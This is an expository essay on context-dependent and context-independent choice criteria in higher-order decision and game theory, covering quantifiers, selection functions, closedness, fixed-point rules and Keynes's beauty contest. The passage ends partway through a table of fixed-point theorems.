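# Context-dependent and context-independent choice criteria in decision and game theory

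## Moves, outcomes and the functions that connect them

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses among options, and game theory extends this to agents whose choices affect one another. Both need a choice criterion, a rule that specifies what the agent finds acceptable in a given situation. Under the usual criterion, the agent ranks the outcomes, or assigns a number to each, and takes an option that leads to the best one within reach. This criterion is context-independent because it depends only on which outcomes are reachable, not on how the agent reaches them. A context-dependent criterion also takes into account which options lead to which outcomes, so it can select different choices in two situations with the same possible outcomes.

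*Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) shows why the connection between moves and outcomes might matter by beginning with a variant of the beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes used to illustrate financial markets. Three judges vote at the same time for contestant A or contestant B, and the majority decides. One judge wants A to win. Another doesn't care who wins and wants only to have voted for the winner. The possible winners are the same for both judges, and ranking A above B fully describes what the first judge wants.

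A ranking of possible winners cannot describe the preference of a judge who wants to vote for the winner. Suppose the other two judges both vote for A. Then A wins whatever the remaining judge does, but this judge is content to have voted for A and sorry to have voted for B. A ranking of winners cannot distinguish these votes, because both produce the same winner. One can redefine an outcome as a record of who voted for whom and rank those records instead, but doing so concedes that the winner's identity alone was not enough to describe the judge's preference.

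### Contexts and their images

A few terms make it possible to say what the ranking leaves out. A *move* is one of the options open to the agent, and X is the set of moves. An *outcome* is what results from a move, and R is the set of outcomes. A *context* is a function p: X → R, which says which outcome each move leads to. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, illustrate the idea with a traveller choosing a flight. Here is a small price list of that kind, with invented numbers:

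| Move | Fare in euros | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | 120 | 0 |
| Noon flight | 90 | 1 |
| Evening flight | 90 | 2 |

If the traveller cares only about money, R is the set of possible fares and the context is the column of fares: p(morning) = 120, p(noon) = 90, p(evening) = 90. The *image* of p, written Im(p), is the set of outcomes that at least one move reaches, here {90, 120}. The image holds less information than p, since it does not record that two flights cost 90 euros, or which two. If the morning flight cost 90 euros and both later flights cost 120, the image would be the same, but someone who cannot get up early would have to pay 120 euros instead of 90.

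The modeller decides what counts as an outcome. For a traveller who dislikes changing planes, R has to contain pairs of a fare and a number of stops. The context then maps the noon flight to (90, 1) and the evening flight to (90, 2), so these two moves, which had the same outcome before, now have different ones.

"Context" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The weather and the traveller's mood matter only if they change p. In a game, the rules and the other players' moves also matter through their effect on p. Once two of the three judges have voted, the remaining judge faces a function from a vote to a winner. If the other two have split, this function is the identity, so whichever contestant the judge votes for wins. If they both voted for A, it is the constant function with value A. The function that swaps the two contestants never arises under majority rule, as Hedges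 and colleagues observe, though it would arise if the contestant with fewer votes won.

This discards information, since quite different situations can produce the same p. But a description of the agent in terms of p alone still applies when the modeller changes the rules or adds players. It also covers uncertain results if R is a set of probability distributions.

### Rules that take a function as input

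Most functions taught at school take a number and return a number, but a *higher-order function* takes another function as its input. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, give a simple example, which sends any function on the real numbers to its value at π. Given the function that rounds down to an integer, it returns 3. The definite integral is also higher-order, because it takes a function and returns a number.

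The familiar case in decision theory is max, which takes the whole function p as its input and returns the largest value of p. Although the usual notation, max over x of p(x), makes x look like the input, x is only a placeholder, and replacing it with y throughout leaves the value unchanged. The companion function argmax also takes p and returns the set of moves at which p reaches its largest value. The thrifty traveller needs min and argmin, which do the same for the smallest value. On the price list, min gives 90 and argmin gives {noon, evening}.

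Treating an agent's rule for choosing as a function of p separates the agent's aim from the situation in which the agent pursues it. Escardó and Oliva illustrate this in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies* with a driver looking for cheap petrol. When prices change, the driver may fill up somewhere else, but only p, which maps each station to its price, has changed. The driver still uses the same rule, which also finds the cheapest hotel or pair of trousers.

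There are two kinds of rule, according to whether the answer consists of outcomes or of moves. A *quantifier* φ takes a context and returns the set of outcomes the agent finds acceptable. A *selection function* ε takes a context and returns the set of moves the agent finds acceptable. In symbols, with P(R) and P(X) for the sets of all subsets of R and of X:

φ: (X → R) → P(R)

ε: (X → R) → P(X)

Maximisation can be expressed as a quantifier or as a selection function. The quantifier returns {r ∈ Im(p) : r ≥ p(x′) for all x′ ∈ X}, which contains just the largest value when there is one, and the selection function is argmax. Quantifiers and selection functions only sort outcomes and moves into acceptable and unacceptable. They don't measure how acceptable each one is, even if the sorting is based on a numerical utility.

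The term "quantifier" comes from logic, where "for all" and "there exists" each take a predicate, which is a function from X to the truth values, and return a truth value. In 1957 Andrzej Mostowski extended the term to any function of that type, and Escardó and Oliva later replaced the truth values with an arbitrary set R.

A rule is *total* if it returns at least one acceptable move or outcome in every context. Hedges and colleagues work mainly with total rules because they hold that an agent must always have some preferred outcome, even if it is only the least bad one. This assumption does not always hold. Maximisation is total when X is finite and non-empty, but not when X is the open interval from 0 to 1, because in the context p(x) = x there is always a larger value. Similarly, a traveller who refuses any fare of 50 euros or more finds nothing acceptable on the price list above.

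### Attainment and the two translations

A total quantifier can select an outcome that no available move produces. For example, someone may regard a million dollars, and nothing less, as a good outcome but have no move that produces it. Their quantifier is total because it always returns an outcome, but it does not help them choose a move.

The missing link between the two kinds of rule is *attainment*. A selection function ε attains a quantifier φ when an accepted move always leads to an accepted outcome:

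if x ∈ ε(p), then p(x) ∈ φ(p), for every context p.

So argmax attains max. A selection function that never accepts any move also passes the test for every φ, because there is no accepted move to check. Hedges and colleagues rule this out in the *Framework* paper by requiring ε to be total, but their definition in *Higher-Order Game Theory* omits the requirement.

A quantifier φ is attainable when some total selection function attains it. This holds exactly when φ(p) and Im(p) overlap in every context p. If a total ε attains φ, then for any move x in ε(p), the outcome p(x) lies in both sets. Conversely, if the two sets always overlap, let ε(p) be the set of all moves x with p(x) in φ(p). This set is never empty, so ε is total, and ε attains φ by construction.

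A selection function can attain a quantifier without returning every move that leads to an acceptable outcome. Hedges and colleagues describe an agent who has one ideal move and is satisfied with any outcome close enough to that move's outcome. Suppose the traveller's ideal is the noon flight and "close enough" means within 20 euros. In this context, the acceptable fares are those from 70 to 110 euros. The selection function that always returns {noon} attains this quantifier, even though it leaves out the evening flight, which costs the same.

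Two recipes turn one kind of rule into the other. To get a quantifier from a selection function ε, take the outcomes of the accepted moves:

{p(x) : x ∈ ε(p)}.

To get a selection function from a quantifier φ, take the moves that have accepted outcomes:

{x ∈ X : p(x) ∈ φ(p)}.

When a selection function ε is total, the quantifier built from it is the smallest one that ε attains. When a quantifier φ is attainable, the selection function built from it is the largest one that attains φ.

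These recipes are not inverses, so it matters which kind of rule one uses. Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest flight and, among equally cheap flights, the earliest. If the noon and evening flights are the cheapest, at 90 each, the traveller accepts only noon, and the accepted outcome is 90. Converting that outcome back to moves gives {noon, evening}, which loses the tie-break. In general, converting from moves to outcomes and back keeps every move that ε accepted and may add others with the same outcome. The added moves can defeat the purpose of the rule, as they do for the judge who wants to back the winner. When the other two judges have voted for A, this judge's rule accepts only a vote for A, and the accepted winner is A. Converting back from that winner also accepts a vote for B, which the judge would regret.

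The round trip that starts from a quantifier loses something else. Going from φ to moves keeps those x for which p(x) ∈ φ(p). Going back to outcomes gives

{p(x) : p(x) ∈ φ(p)} = φ(p) ∩ Im(p).

The trip drops any outcome that φ accepts but no move reaches. So it returns φ itself only if φ(p) ⊆ Im(p) in every context, meaning that φ accepts only reachable outcomes. Hedges and colleagues state the equality without this condition in the *Framework* paper and again in *Higher-Order Game Theory*. As stated, it is false. Their own agent with an ideal move is a counterexample, since the range from 70 to 110 euros comes back as the single fare 90. Requiring φ to be attainable would not fix the claim, because the quantifier in this example is attainable. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* gives the condition that does work in a remark, calls it strong attainability, and explains that the weaker notion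 has been enough for its purposes.

Quantifiers that accept outcomes outside the image also arise in ordinary cases. Escardó and Oliva model a player with numerical payoffs by a rule that accepts every list of payoffs in which the player's own entry equals the best the player can get. If moving left yields (3, 1) and moving right yields (2, 5), with the player's own payoff first, the rule accepts (3, 1), but it also accepts (3, 7), which neither move produces.

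A quantifier φ can accept outcomes that no move produces in a context p. An unreachable outcome never makes a move acceptable, so φ and its trimmed version φ(p) ∩ Im(p) accept exactly the same moves. Unreachable outcomes matter more when comparing accepted outcomes across contexts, because two quantifiers that accept the same moves can still differ over them.

### Where the framework came from

These ideas began in proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects. Logicians use a technique called bar recursion to extract computations from proofs that do not explicitly contain any. To explain this technique, Escardó and Oliva (2010) showed in *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion and Backward Induction* that it can be understood as a generalisation of backward induction, the method of solving a sequential game by starting from the last move.

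In that paper, a quantifier φ returned a single outcome, a selection function ε returned a single move, and ε attained φ when φ(p) = p(ε(p)) for every p. A wide range of known results has this form. By the mean value theorem, every continuous function p on the interval from 0 to 1 takes its average value at some point a, so the integral of p equals p(a). Another example is the drinker paradox, which states that in any pub there is a person who drinks if and only if everyone drinks. That person can be anyone if everyone drinks, and otherwise anyone who is sober. In each example, the selection function takes p and returns the point or the person.

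In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies* (2011), Escardó and Oliva let a quantifier accept several outcomes, while a selection function still picked a single move. Oliva and Jules Hedges, both computer scientists in London, then brought the theory into economics with Evguenia Shprits, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, who worked in that field. (Shprits also appears in print as Sprits and as Winschel.) The five issued *Context dependent games as quantifiers and selection functions* (2014) as a working paper at the University of Mannheim. The *Framework* paper also dates from 2014, although the current copy is dated 2018, and the two papers on decisions and on games followed in 2015. The group made selection functions set-valued as well, because argmax often returns more than one move. Work on the logical side has continued in parallel. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) contains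 a version of the theory for games of perfect information in which the proof assistant Agda checks every proof.

Hedges and colleagues object to the usual way of modelling the judge who wants to back the winner. An economist can work out the result of every combination of votes, write 1 wherever the judge has voted for the winner and 0 elsewhere, and then let the judge maximise that number. By then, they argue, the economist has already solved the judge's problem and left the judge only a choice between 1 and 0. They leave open whether their own description or the economist's better suits a given phenomenon.

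That caution seems right, because the definition of a quantifier lets an agent accept any outcomes in any context. Calling an agent a quantifier therefore predicts nothing until we specify which quantifier. The idea begins to gain content when we distinguish quantifiers that depend only on Im(p), as max does, from those that depend on p itself.

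## Two tests of whether process matters

If we exchange the two fares on the price list, so that the morning flight costs 90 euros and the later flights cost 120, the image stays the same. A traveller who wants the lowest fare still accepts 90 euros. A late riser, who wants the lowest fare among the later flights, now accepts 120 euros instead of 90, because that answer also depends on which flight has which fare.

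Hedges and colleagues build their definition on this kind of comparison. A quantifier φ is context-independent if, for all contexts p and p′,

Im(p) = Im(p′) implies φ(p) = φ(p′).

A rule is context-dependent if two contexts have the same image but different accepted outcomes. One such pair is therefore enough to show that the late riser's rule is context-dependent, while a proof of context-independence has to cover every pair.

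### Rules that use only the image

A context-independent quantifier works in two steps: find the set of reachable outcomes, then apply a fixed rule to that set. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges and colleagues prove that φ is context-independent exactly when

φ(p) = f(Im(p)) for every context p,

where f is a function from sets of outcomes to sets of outcomes. For the thrifty traveller, f sends each set of fares to its smallest member.

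If φ(p) = f(Im(p)), then two contexts with the same image give f the same input, so φ returns the same outcomes for both. Conversely, suppose φ is context-independent, and let S be the image of at least one context. All contexts with image S have the same accepted outcomes, so we can define f(S) as that common value. Then φ(p) = f(Im(p)) for every p.

Hedges and colleagues also assume that |X| ≥ |R|, meaning there are at least as many moves as outcomes. For each set S of outcomes, their proof picks a context with image S and defines f(S) as what φ accepts in that context. With too few moves, some sets have no such context. For example, if an agent has two moves and there are three possible outcomes, no context has all three in its image. But φ then does not depend on the value of f on that set, so we can choose any value. The equivalence therefore holds without the assumption, which only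 ensures that φ determines f on every nonempty set. The empty set is never an image, because a context with at least one move has at least one outcome.

Hedges and colleagues call f a choice function, but their f can return outcomes outside the set it is given, which economists' choice functions usually cannot. For example, the agent who accepts only a million dollars has a context-independent quantifier, with an f that returns a million dollars for every set.

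A quantifier can also be context-dependent solely because the unreachable outcomes it accepts differ between two contexts. These differences don't affect choice, and applying the definition to the trimmed quantifier φ(p) ∩ Im(p) removes them.

### Moves that lead to the same outcome

We cannot detect everything an agent cares about by comparing accepted outcomes. For instance, the judge who wants to back the winner can prefer one of two votes that elect the same candidate. We can detect this preference only by comparing two moves within one context.

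In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges and colleagues call a selection function ε closed if

x ∈ ε(p) and p(x) = p(x′) together imply x′ ∈ ε(p).

A context groups moves that share an outcome, and a closed rule accepts or rejects each group as a whole. For example, if the noon and evening flights both cost 90 euros and the morning flight costs 120, a closed rule must accept both 90-euro flights or neither. This allows only four of the eight possible sets of accepted flights: none, morning alone, noon and evening, or all three.

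Closedness is the condition under which a rule survives translation into outcomes and back. Write ε* for the selection function that results from the round trip. It accepts every move that shares an outcome with a move that ε accepts:

ε*(p) = {x′ ∈ X : p(x′) = p(x) for some x ∈ ε(p)}.

The claim is that ε is closed exactly when ε* = ε. Every move in ε(p) is also in ε*(p), since it shares an outcome with itself. Now suppose ε is closed and x′ is in ε*(p). Some x in ε(p) has the same outcome as x′, so x′ is also in ε(p) because ε is closed. The two sets are therefore equal. Conversely, suppose ε* = ε, x is in ε(p), and p(x′) = p(x). Then x′ is in ε*(p) by definition, and hence in ε(p), so ε is closed.

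The closed selection functions are therefore exactly those that come from some quantifier. A selection function of the form {x : p(x) ∈ φ(p)} is closed because it accepts both or neither of any two moves with the same outcome. Conversely, a closed ε has this form because converting it to its quantifier and back gives ε again. If ε is not closed, the best substitute that treats equal outcomes equally is ε*, the smallest closed selection function that accepts everything ε accepts.

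### Four combinations

Context-independence is a property of quantifiers, while closedness is a property of selection functions. To apply both to one rule, the *Framework* paper starts from a selection function ε and calls it context-independent if the quantifier {p(x) : x ∈ ε(p)} is context-independent.

The comparison across contexts must concern accepted outcomes rather than accepted moves, because an agent who cares only about outcomes has to change moves when the outcomes change places. If move a yields 1 and move b yields 0, argmax accepts a. If the two payoffs are exchanged, argmax accepts b, although the image is still {0, 1}. Argmax would therefore fail a test that left out the quantifier and required ε to accept the same moves in any two contexts with the same image.

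With that settled, all four combinations of the two properties occur:

| | Context-independent quantifier | Context-dependent quantifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Argmax | Most reachable outcome |
| **Not closed** | Argmax, with ties broken by the name of the move | Fixed point, with three candidates |

Argmax is context-independent because the largest value of p depends only on Im(p). It is closed because, if two moves have the same payoff, either both attain the largest value or neither does.

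The rule "most reachable outcome" accepts the outcome that the most moves lead to, along with all of those moves. It accepts 90 euros when two flights cost 90 and one costs 120, but 120 euros when one flight costs 90 and two cost 120. The image is the same in both cases, so the quantifier is context-dependent. The selection function is closed, because moves with the same outcome are counted together.

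Breaking ties has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent takes the move with the highest payoff and breaks ties alphabetically. The accepted payoff is always max(p), so the quantifier is the ordinary context-independent one. But if moves a and b both yield the highest payoff, the agent accepts a and rejects b.

A rule with both properties always has the form

ε(p) = {x ∈ X : p(x) ∈ f(Im(p))}.

That is, f marks some of the reachable outcomes as acceptable, and the agent accepts every move that leads to one of them. This follows from the two proofs above, which show that a closed ε comes from its own quantifier and that a context-independent quantifier is some f applied to the image. Any rule that cannot take this form is process-sensitive.

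### Fixed points with two candidates and with three

The remaining cell of the table holds the fixed-point rule, which Hedges and colleagues call their prototypical example of a context-dependent quantifier. It applies when moves and outcomes belong to the same set X, and it accepts every x with p(x) = x, or all of X if there is no such x. To show that the rule is context-dependent, they compare two functions on the real numbers, p(x) = x and p′(x) = −x. Both have all the real numbers as their image, but every number is a fixed point of p, while only 0 is a fixed point of p′.

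That argument is correct for the real numbers. Their main application of the rule, however, is the judge who wants to back the winner, and this judge has only two candidates to choose from. There are just four functions from {A, B} to itself, so we can check them all:

| Context | Vote for A elects | Vote for B elects | Image | Fixed-point rule accepts | Moves accepted after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
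| Always A | A | A | {A} | {A} | {A, B} |
| Always B | B | B | {B} | {B} | {A, B} |
| Identity | A | B | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Swap | B | A | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |

The fixed-point rule, as a quantifier, returns the image in all four contexts. The identity and the swap are the only contexts with the same image, and the rule accepts the same outcomes in both. So the standard example of a context-dependent quantifier is context-independent when there are two candidates. This fits the judge, who doesn't mind which candidate wins and therefore accepts any candidate who can win.

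The judge's concern for process appears only when we read the accepted set as a set of votes. In the context "always A", the rule accepts a vote for A and rejects a vote for B, though both elect A, so the selection function is not closed. As the last column shows, translating the rule into outcomes and back makes it accept both votes in every context, which loses the judge's aim entirely. Hedges and colleagues remark that a selection function describes this judge better than the corresponding quantifier does. One reason, visible in the table, is that the quantifier contains no information beyond the image.

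The result depends partly on the convention for contexts without a fixed point. Under the identity, either vote backs the winner, while under the swap neither does. If the rule accepts everything under the swap, it doesn't distinguish a judge who cannot back the winner from one who always does. If it accepted nothing, the identity and the swap would have different accepted outcomes, and the quantifier would be context-dependent. Hedges and colleagues use both conventions. Their general definition accepts everything when there is no fixed point, but their formula for the individual judge is just the set of fixed points, which is empty under the swap. The choice makes no difference under majority rule, because the swap never arises. The other three contexts all have different images, so no quantifier could show context-dependence there.

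With three candidates, the convention no longer matters. Compare the identity with the function that fixes A and swaps B and C:

| Context | Vote for A elects | Vote for B elects | Vote for C elects | Accepted winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A | B | C | {A, B, C} |
| B and C swapped | A | C | B | {A} |

All three candidates can win in both contexts, but the accepted winners differ, so the quantifier is context-dependent. Six contexts have all three candidates in their image. Under the identity, the rule accepts all three winners. Under each of the three functions that swap a pair, it accepts only the candidate left in place. The other two functions cycle all three candidates and have no fixed point, so the convention applies and the rule accepts all three. These six contexts have the same image but give four different sets of accepted winners.

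The rule is still not closed, for the same reason as before. In the context "always A", it accepts a vote for A and rejects votes for B and C. The two failures come from different contexts. When all three candidates can win, exactly one vote elects each of them, so no two votes with the same outcome can be compared. "Always A" is the only context with the image {A}, so there is no second context to compare it with.

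Adding a third candidate to an ordinary election does not, however, produce context-dependence. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins, with a fixed order for breaking ties. If C wins when the judge votes for someone else, C also wins when the judge switches to C, since the switch adds a vote for C and takes one from a rival. Every candidate who can win is therefore a fixed point, and the fixed-point quantifier again returns exactly the image. Only a much odder voting rule would let a vote for B elect C and a vote for C elect B. So in an ordinary election, the judge's process-sensitivity lies entirely in the failure of closedness, however many candidates there are.

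### Renaming the moves

Context-dependent quantifiers can use very different amounts of information. "Most reachable outcome" uses the number of moves that lead to each outcome, while the late riser's rule depends on which flights those moves are. We can tell these cases apart by renaming the moves.

Let σ be a permutation of X, that is, a function that rearranges the moves without merging any of them. In the renamed context p∘σ, move x leads to the outcome that σ(x) led to before. A quantifier is unaffected by renaming if

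φ(p∘σ) = φ(p) for every context p and every permutation σ.

Renaming never changes the image, so every context-independent quantifier meets this condition. Some context-dependent quantifiers also meet it. For example, renaming does not affect "most reachable outcome", because rearranging the flights does not change how many of them cost 90 euros.

When X is finite, the quantifiers unaffected by renaming are exactly those that depend only on the number of moves leading to each outcome. Renaming preserves these numbers, so any quantifier that depends only on them is unaffected. Conversely, suppose two contexts have the same number of moves for each outcome. We can pair the moves that lead to 90 euros in one context with those that lead to 90 euros in the other, and do the same for every other fare. This pairing is a permutation that turns one context into the other, so an unaffected quantifier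 must accept the same outcomes in both. A context-independent quantifier depends only on which of these numbers are zero.

The late riser's quantifier fails even the weaker condition. If the morning, noon and evening flights cost 90, 120 and 150 euros, the late riser accepts 120. Exchanging the morning and noon fares lowers the accepted fare to 90. The fixed-point quantifier with three candidates also fails, because the function that swaps B and C is the identity with two votes renamed.

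Yet the fixed-point rule does not favour any particular candidate. If we exchange the names B and C everywhere, for both the candidates and the votes, the fixed points exchange names too and nothing else changes. The rule depends on whether the name on the ballot matches the name of the winner, and renaming only the votes breaks that match.

A similar condition for selection functions links renaming to closedness. Suppose that renaming the moves by a permutation σ only ever renames the accepted moves, so that x is acceptable in p∘σ exactly when σ(x) is acceptable in p. Then the selection function must be closed. To see why, let x and x′ have the same outcome in p, and let σ swap them and leave all other moves alone. The swap doesn't change the context, so p∘σ = p, and x′ is therefore acceptable in p exactly when x is. A rule that is not closed must therefore depend on something about the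 moves besides their outcomes, such as their alphabetical order or whether they match the winner's name.

Closedness doesn't guarantee this symmetry. The late riser could accept any flight whose fare equals the lowest fare among the later flights, even a morning flight. That selection function is closed, but only the noon and evening flights determine the acceptable fare.

### The second most expensive wine

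An agent's choices can look irregular without depending on process. Hedges and colleagues take an example from Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, in which a diner always orders the second most expensive wine. The moves are the wines, and the outcomes are their prices. If the bottles cost 20, 30 and 40 euros, the diner orders the 30-euro bottle, but switches to the 20-euro one if the restaurant runs out of the 40-euro wine.

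This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard consistency condition under which removing an option that the agent would not have chosen should not change the choice. No ranking of prices can reproduce the diner's behaviour, because the longer menu requires 30 to rank above 20 and the shorter one requires the reverse. The diner's choice is *menu-dependent*, meaning that whether a price is acceptable depends on what else is on offer.

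But the diner's rule is both context-independent and closed. One needs only the set of prices to find the acceptable price, and every wine at that price is equally acceptable. If all the wines on a menu cost the same, there is no second-highest price, so the definition needs an addition. The simplest is to accept the only price there is.

The two conditions do not conflict, because they concern different comparisons. Context-independence compares contexts with the same image, while the independence of irrelevant alternatives compares a larger set of options with a smaller one. A context-independent quantifier can use any function f, including one that treats {20, 30} quite differently from {20, 30, 40}. With three possible outcomes, there are 189 functions that accept at least one member of every non-empty set and nothing outside it. Only 13 of them choose the best outcomes according to some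 ranking, even if we allow ties.

Conversely, a context-dependent rule can produce consistent choices from shorter and longer lists. Under the late riser's rule, for example, removing a flight that the late riser would not have taken never changes the choice.

Small changes in the wording of the wine rule can change whether it is context-dependent. Suppose the diner counts bottles rather than prices. If the wines cost 40, 40 and 30 euros, the second most expensive bottle costs 40. If they cost 40, 30 and 30, it costs 30. Both menus have the same set of prices but lead to different choices, so this version is context-dependent, though renaming the wines does not affect it.

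Hedges and colleagues suggest another variation, in which the diner first narrows the menu to Chardonnays, if there are any, and then orders the second most expensive of those. They present it alongside their context-independent rules. With prices as the only outcomes, it does not belong there. Suppose a restaurant has two Chardonnays and a Riesling:

| | First Chardonnay | Second Chardonnay | Riesling | Accepted price |
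|---|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Second menu | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The two menus have the same prices, but the diner accepts a different price on each. If an outcome records the grape as well as the price, the rule becomes context-independent, because the image then contains everything the diner uses. A claim that a rule is context-independent therefore has to specify the set of outcomes.

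Neither property shows why someone follows a rule. Hedges and colleagues point out that ordering the second most expensive wine could be a habit or the visible part of a wider rational plan. The quantifier describes the choices in both cases.

### Different names for the same properties

The terminology shifted as the theory developed. In the *Framework* paper, Hedges and colleagues describe the judges who want to back the winner as having context-dependent selection functions. Under the paper's definition, a selection function is context-dependent only if its quantifier is. With two candidates and the paper's convention for contexts without a fixed point, the judges' quantifier returns exactly the image, so it is not context-dependent and the label is wrong for the paper's leading example.

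*Higher-Order Game Theory* contains a closely parallel discussion of the judges. The *Framework* paper warned that an equilibrium based on outcomes was unsuitable for "context-dependent quantifiers", whereas Hedges and colleagues here give the same warning about "non-closed selection functions". The new wording identifies the property that causes the problem, and Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2017) kept that wording in *Selection Equilibria of Higher-Order Games*.

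Closed selection functions are also called "consequentialist" because they treat two moves alike whenever the consequences are alike. The name can mislead, since "most reachable outcome" is consequentialist in this sense even though it counts the routes to each outcome. In this terminology, "context-independent" applies only to closed rules, so it is the stronger condition. Argmax with alphabetical tie-breaking is therefore not context-independent in this terminology, although it is under the definition in the *Framework* paper.

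## Rules that look for a fixed point

To apply the fixed-point rule, a judge who wants to back the winner first works out the context p, which maps each possible vote to a winner. The judge then keeps each vote x with p(x) = x. If no vote meets this condition, the judge needs a default, such as treating every vote as equally acceptable.

If the other two judges have split, a vote either way passes. If they have both voted for A, only a vote for A passes.

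A judge who wants A to win, by contrast, has to vote for A when the others have split, but may vote either way when they agree, since the result will be the same. A judge who wants to back the winner is restricted only when the vote can't change the result.

The fixed-point rule compares each move with its own outcome, whereas a maximiser compares the outcomes of different moves, as when the thrifty traveller checks that no other fare is lower. Under the fixed-point rule, the other moves matter only if no move equals its own outcome.

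### Matching and differing

A small change to the rule describes people who want to coordinate. Hedges and colleagues give the example of two strangers who want to meet in New York, where each can go to Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building. An outcome is a pair that records where each of them goes. The first stranger accepts a move x if the second entry of the outcome p(x) is also x. If the second stranger has settled on Grand Central, the first accepts only Grand Central. If the second will follow the first anywhere, the first accepts both places. If the second will always avoid the first, the first accepts neither.

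A player can end up with someone without matching that person's move. Hedges and colleagues also describe a couple who choose between the ballet and a football match. In one version, the couple agree that if the husband chooses football and his wife isn't there, he must join her at the ballet. When she chooses the ballet, both of his moves take him there, so he can choose either if he only wants to be with her. Under the fixed-point rule, he can choose only the ballet, because football doesn't match her move. The rule that Hedges and colleagues give the couple requires only that they end up together, so it is not process-sensitive.

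In the second part of their rule, the wife prefers moves that lead to the ballet and the husband prefers moves that lead to football, but only among moves that bring the couple together. Without the agreement, these preferences never affect a choice. If the husband has chosen football, the wife can join him only by choosing football, so she does. Under the agreement, she can also choose the ballet and he will have to come, so she follows her preference and chooses it.

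Differentiation, the opposite of coordination, accepts the moves with p(x) ≠ x. Hedges and colleagues call a voter who follows this rule a "punk". If the other two judges have voted for A, the punk votes for B. Similarly, in matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ.

Differentiation also describes minority games, in which an odd number of people each choose one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. Let p map a player's choice to the side that ends up larger. The player wants p(x) ≠ x, which is impossible only if the others split evenly, because the player's own choice then creates the majority. In general, some move satisfies the differentiation rule unless every move is a fixed point. On a set of n moves, this happens in only one of the nⁿ possible contexts, the identity function.

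The two rules also differ in whether the accepted moves match their outcomes. If x is a fixed point, its outcome is also x, so they always match under the fixed-point rule. Under the differentiation rule, a punk can vote for B when the others support A, and B is an accepted vote even though A wins. Hedges and colleagues observe that, of the two, only the fixed-point rule attains itself when read as a quantifier.

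### Keynes's newspaper competition

The judge who wants to back the winner comes from chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes compares professional investors to readers who enter a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win should therefore choose the faces that the others are likely to choose, while the others reason in the same way. Similarly, Keynes argues, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment that you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.

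In the three-judge model, as in Keynes's contest, success depends on agreeing with a collective result, whatever the judge thinks of the contestants. The judge's own vote also counts towards that result, just as each reader is one of the competitors in Keynes's contest, which is why p can depend on the judge's move.

But the model replaces closeness with an exact match. A judge choosing between two candidates either picks the winner or doesn't, whereas a newspaper reader choosing six faces from a hundred has 1,192,052,400 possible entries and can come close to the average without matching it. The model also removes the rivalry, since all three judges can back the winner but only the closest reader wins the newspaper's prize.

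The most important omission from the fixed-point rule is the problem of predicting what others will choose. Keynes's readers have to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believes that some people go further. The judge in the model already knows p, which contains the other votes, so the rule describes only what Keynes's reader is trying to achieve.

### Two thirds of the average

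Economists also use the name "beauty contest" for a game with numbers. According to *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*, Alain Ledoux invented it and Rosemarie Nagel first ran it in a laboratory. *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) describes a version in which all players name a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The winner is the player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds.

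Suppose there are three players and the other two numbers sum to 100. If the remaining player names x, the average is (x + 100)/3, so the target is

p(x) = (2/3) × (x + 100)/3 = (2/9)(x + 100).

The fixed-point rule selects the guess that equals the target it produces. Solving x = (2/9)(x + 100) gives 7x = 200, so x = 200/7, or about 28.6. Guessing 33.3, two thirds of the other players' average of 50, would be a mistake because the guess itself enters the average and makes the target 29.6.

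A player can win without hitting the target. If the other two players guess 40 and 60, any guess above 8 and below 40 wins outright. If they guess 0 and 100, any guess above 0 and below 80 wins outright. The sum is 100 in both cases, so p and its fixed point are the same, but the winning guesses differ. A model of someone who wants the prize would have to include who wins, as well as the target, in the outcome.

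If all three players hit the target, they must all have named the same number c, so c = (2/3)c, which gives c = 0. Everyone naming 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own. Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, point out that Keynes's competition corresponds to a fraction of 1 instead of two thirds. Any number can then be an equilibrium if everyone names it.

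People who play the game for the first time rarely name 0. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, had 72 students suggest a number to a teammate and explain it. The mean suggestion was 36.56, close to the 36.73 Nagel found in 1995, and only three students identified 0 as the equilibrium. Duffy and Nagel report that players commonly start from 50 and multiply by two thirds one or more times, which gives 33.3, then 22.2, then 14.8.

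These results don't show whether people follow the fixed-point rule, because the players didn't know the other players' numbers and so didn't know p. They first had to predict those numbers, which is the part of Keynes's problem that the rule omits.

Two-player games don't settle the question either. With two players, the fixed point is half the other person's number, but the lower number always wins. Against 60, for example, the fixed-point rule accepts only 30, although 0 would also win. Grosskopf and Nagel found that only 13 of 132 players chose 0 in the first round when they played this version first. When players saw each other's choices after every round, 25 of 34 chose 0 by the tenth. But players would approach 0 whether they were trying to win or kept naming half of the other person's last number.

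### When a fixed point exists

Three standard theorems guarantee a fixed point under different conditions:

| Theorem | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | X is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space, and p: X → X is continuous | At least one fixed point |
| Banach | X is a non-empty complete metric space, and p: X → X shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor k < 1 | Exactly one fixed point, which repeated application of p approaches from any start |
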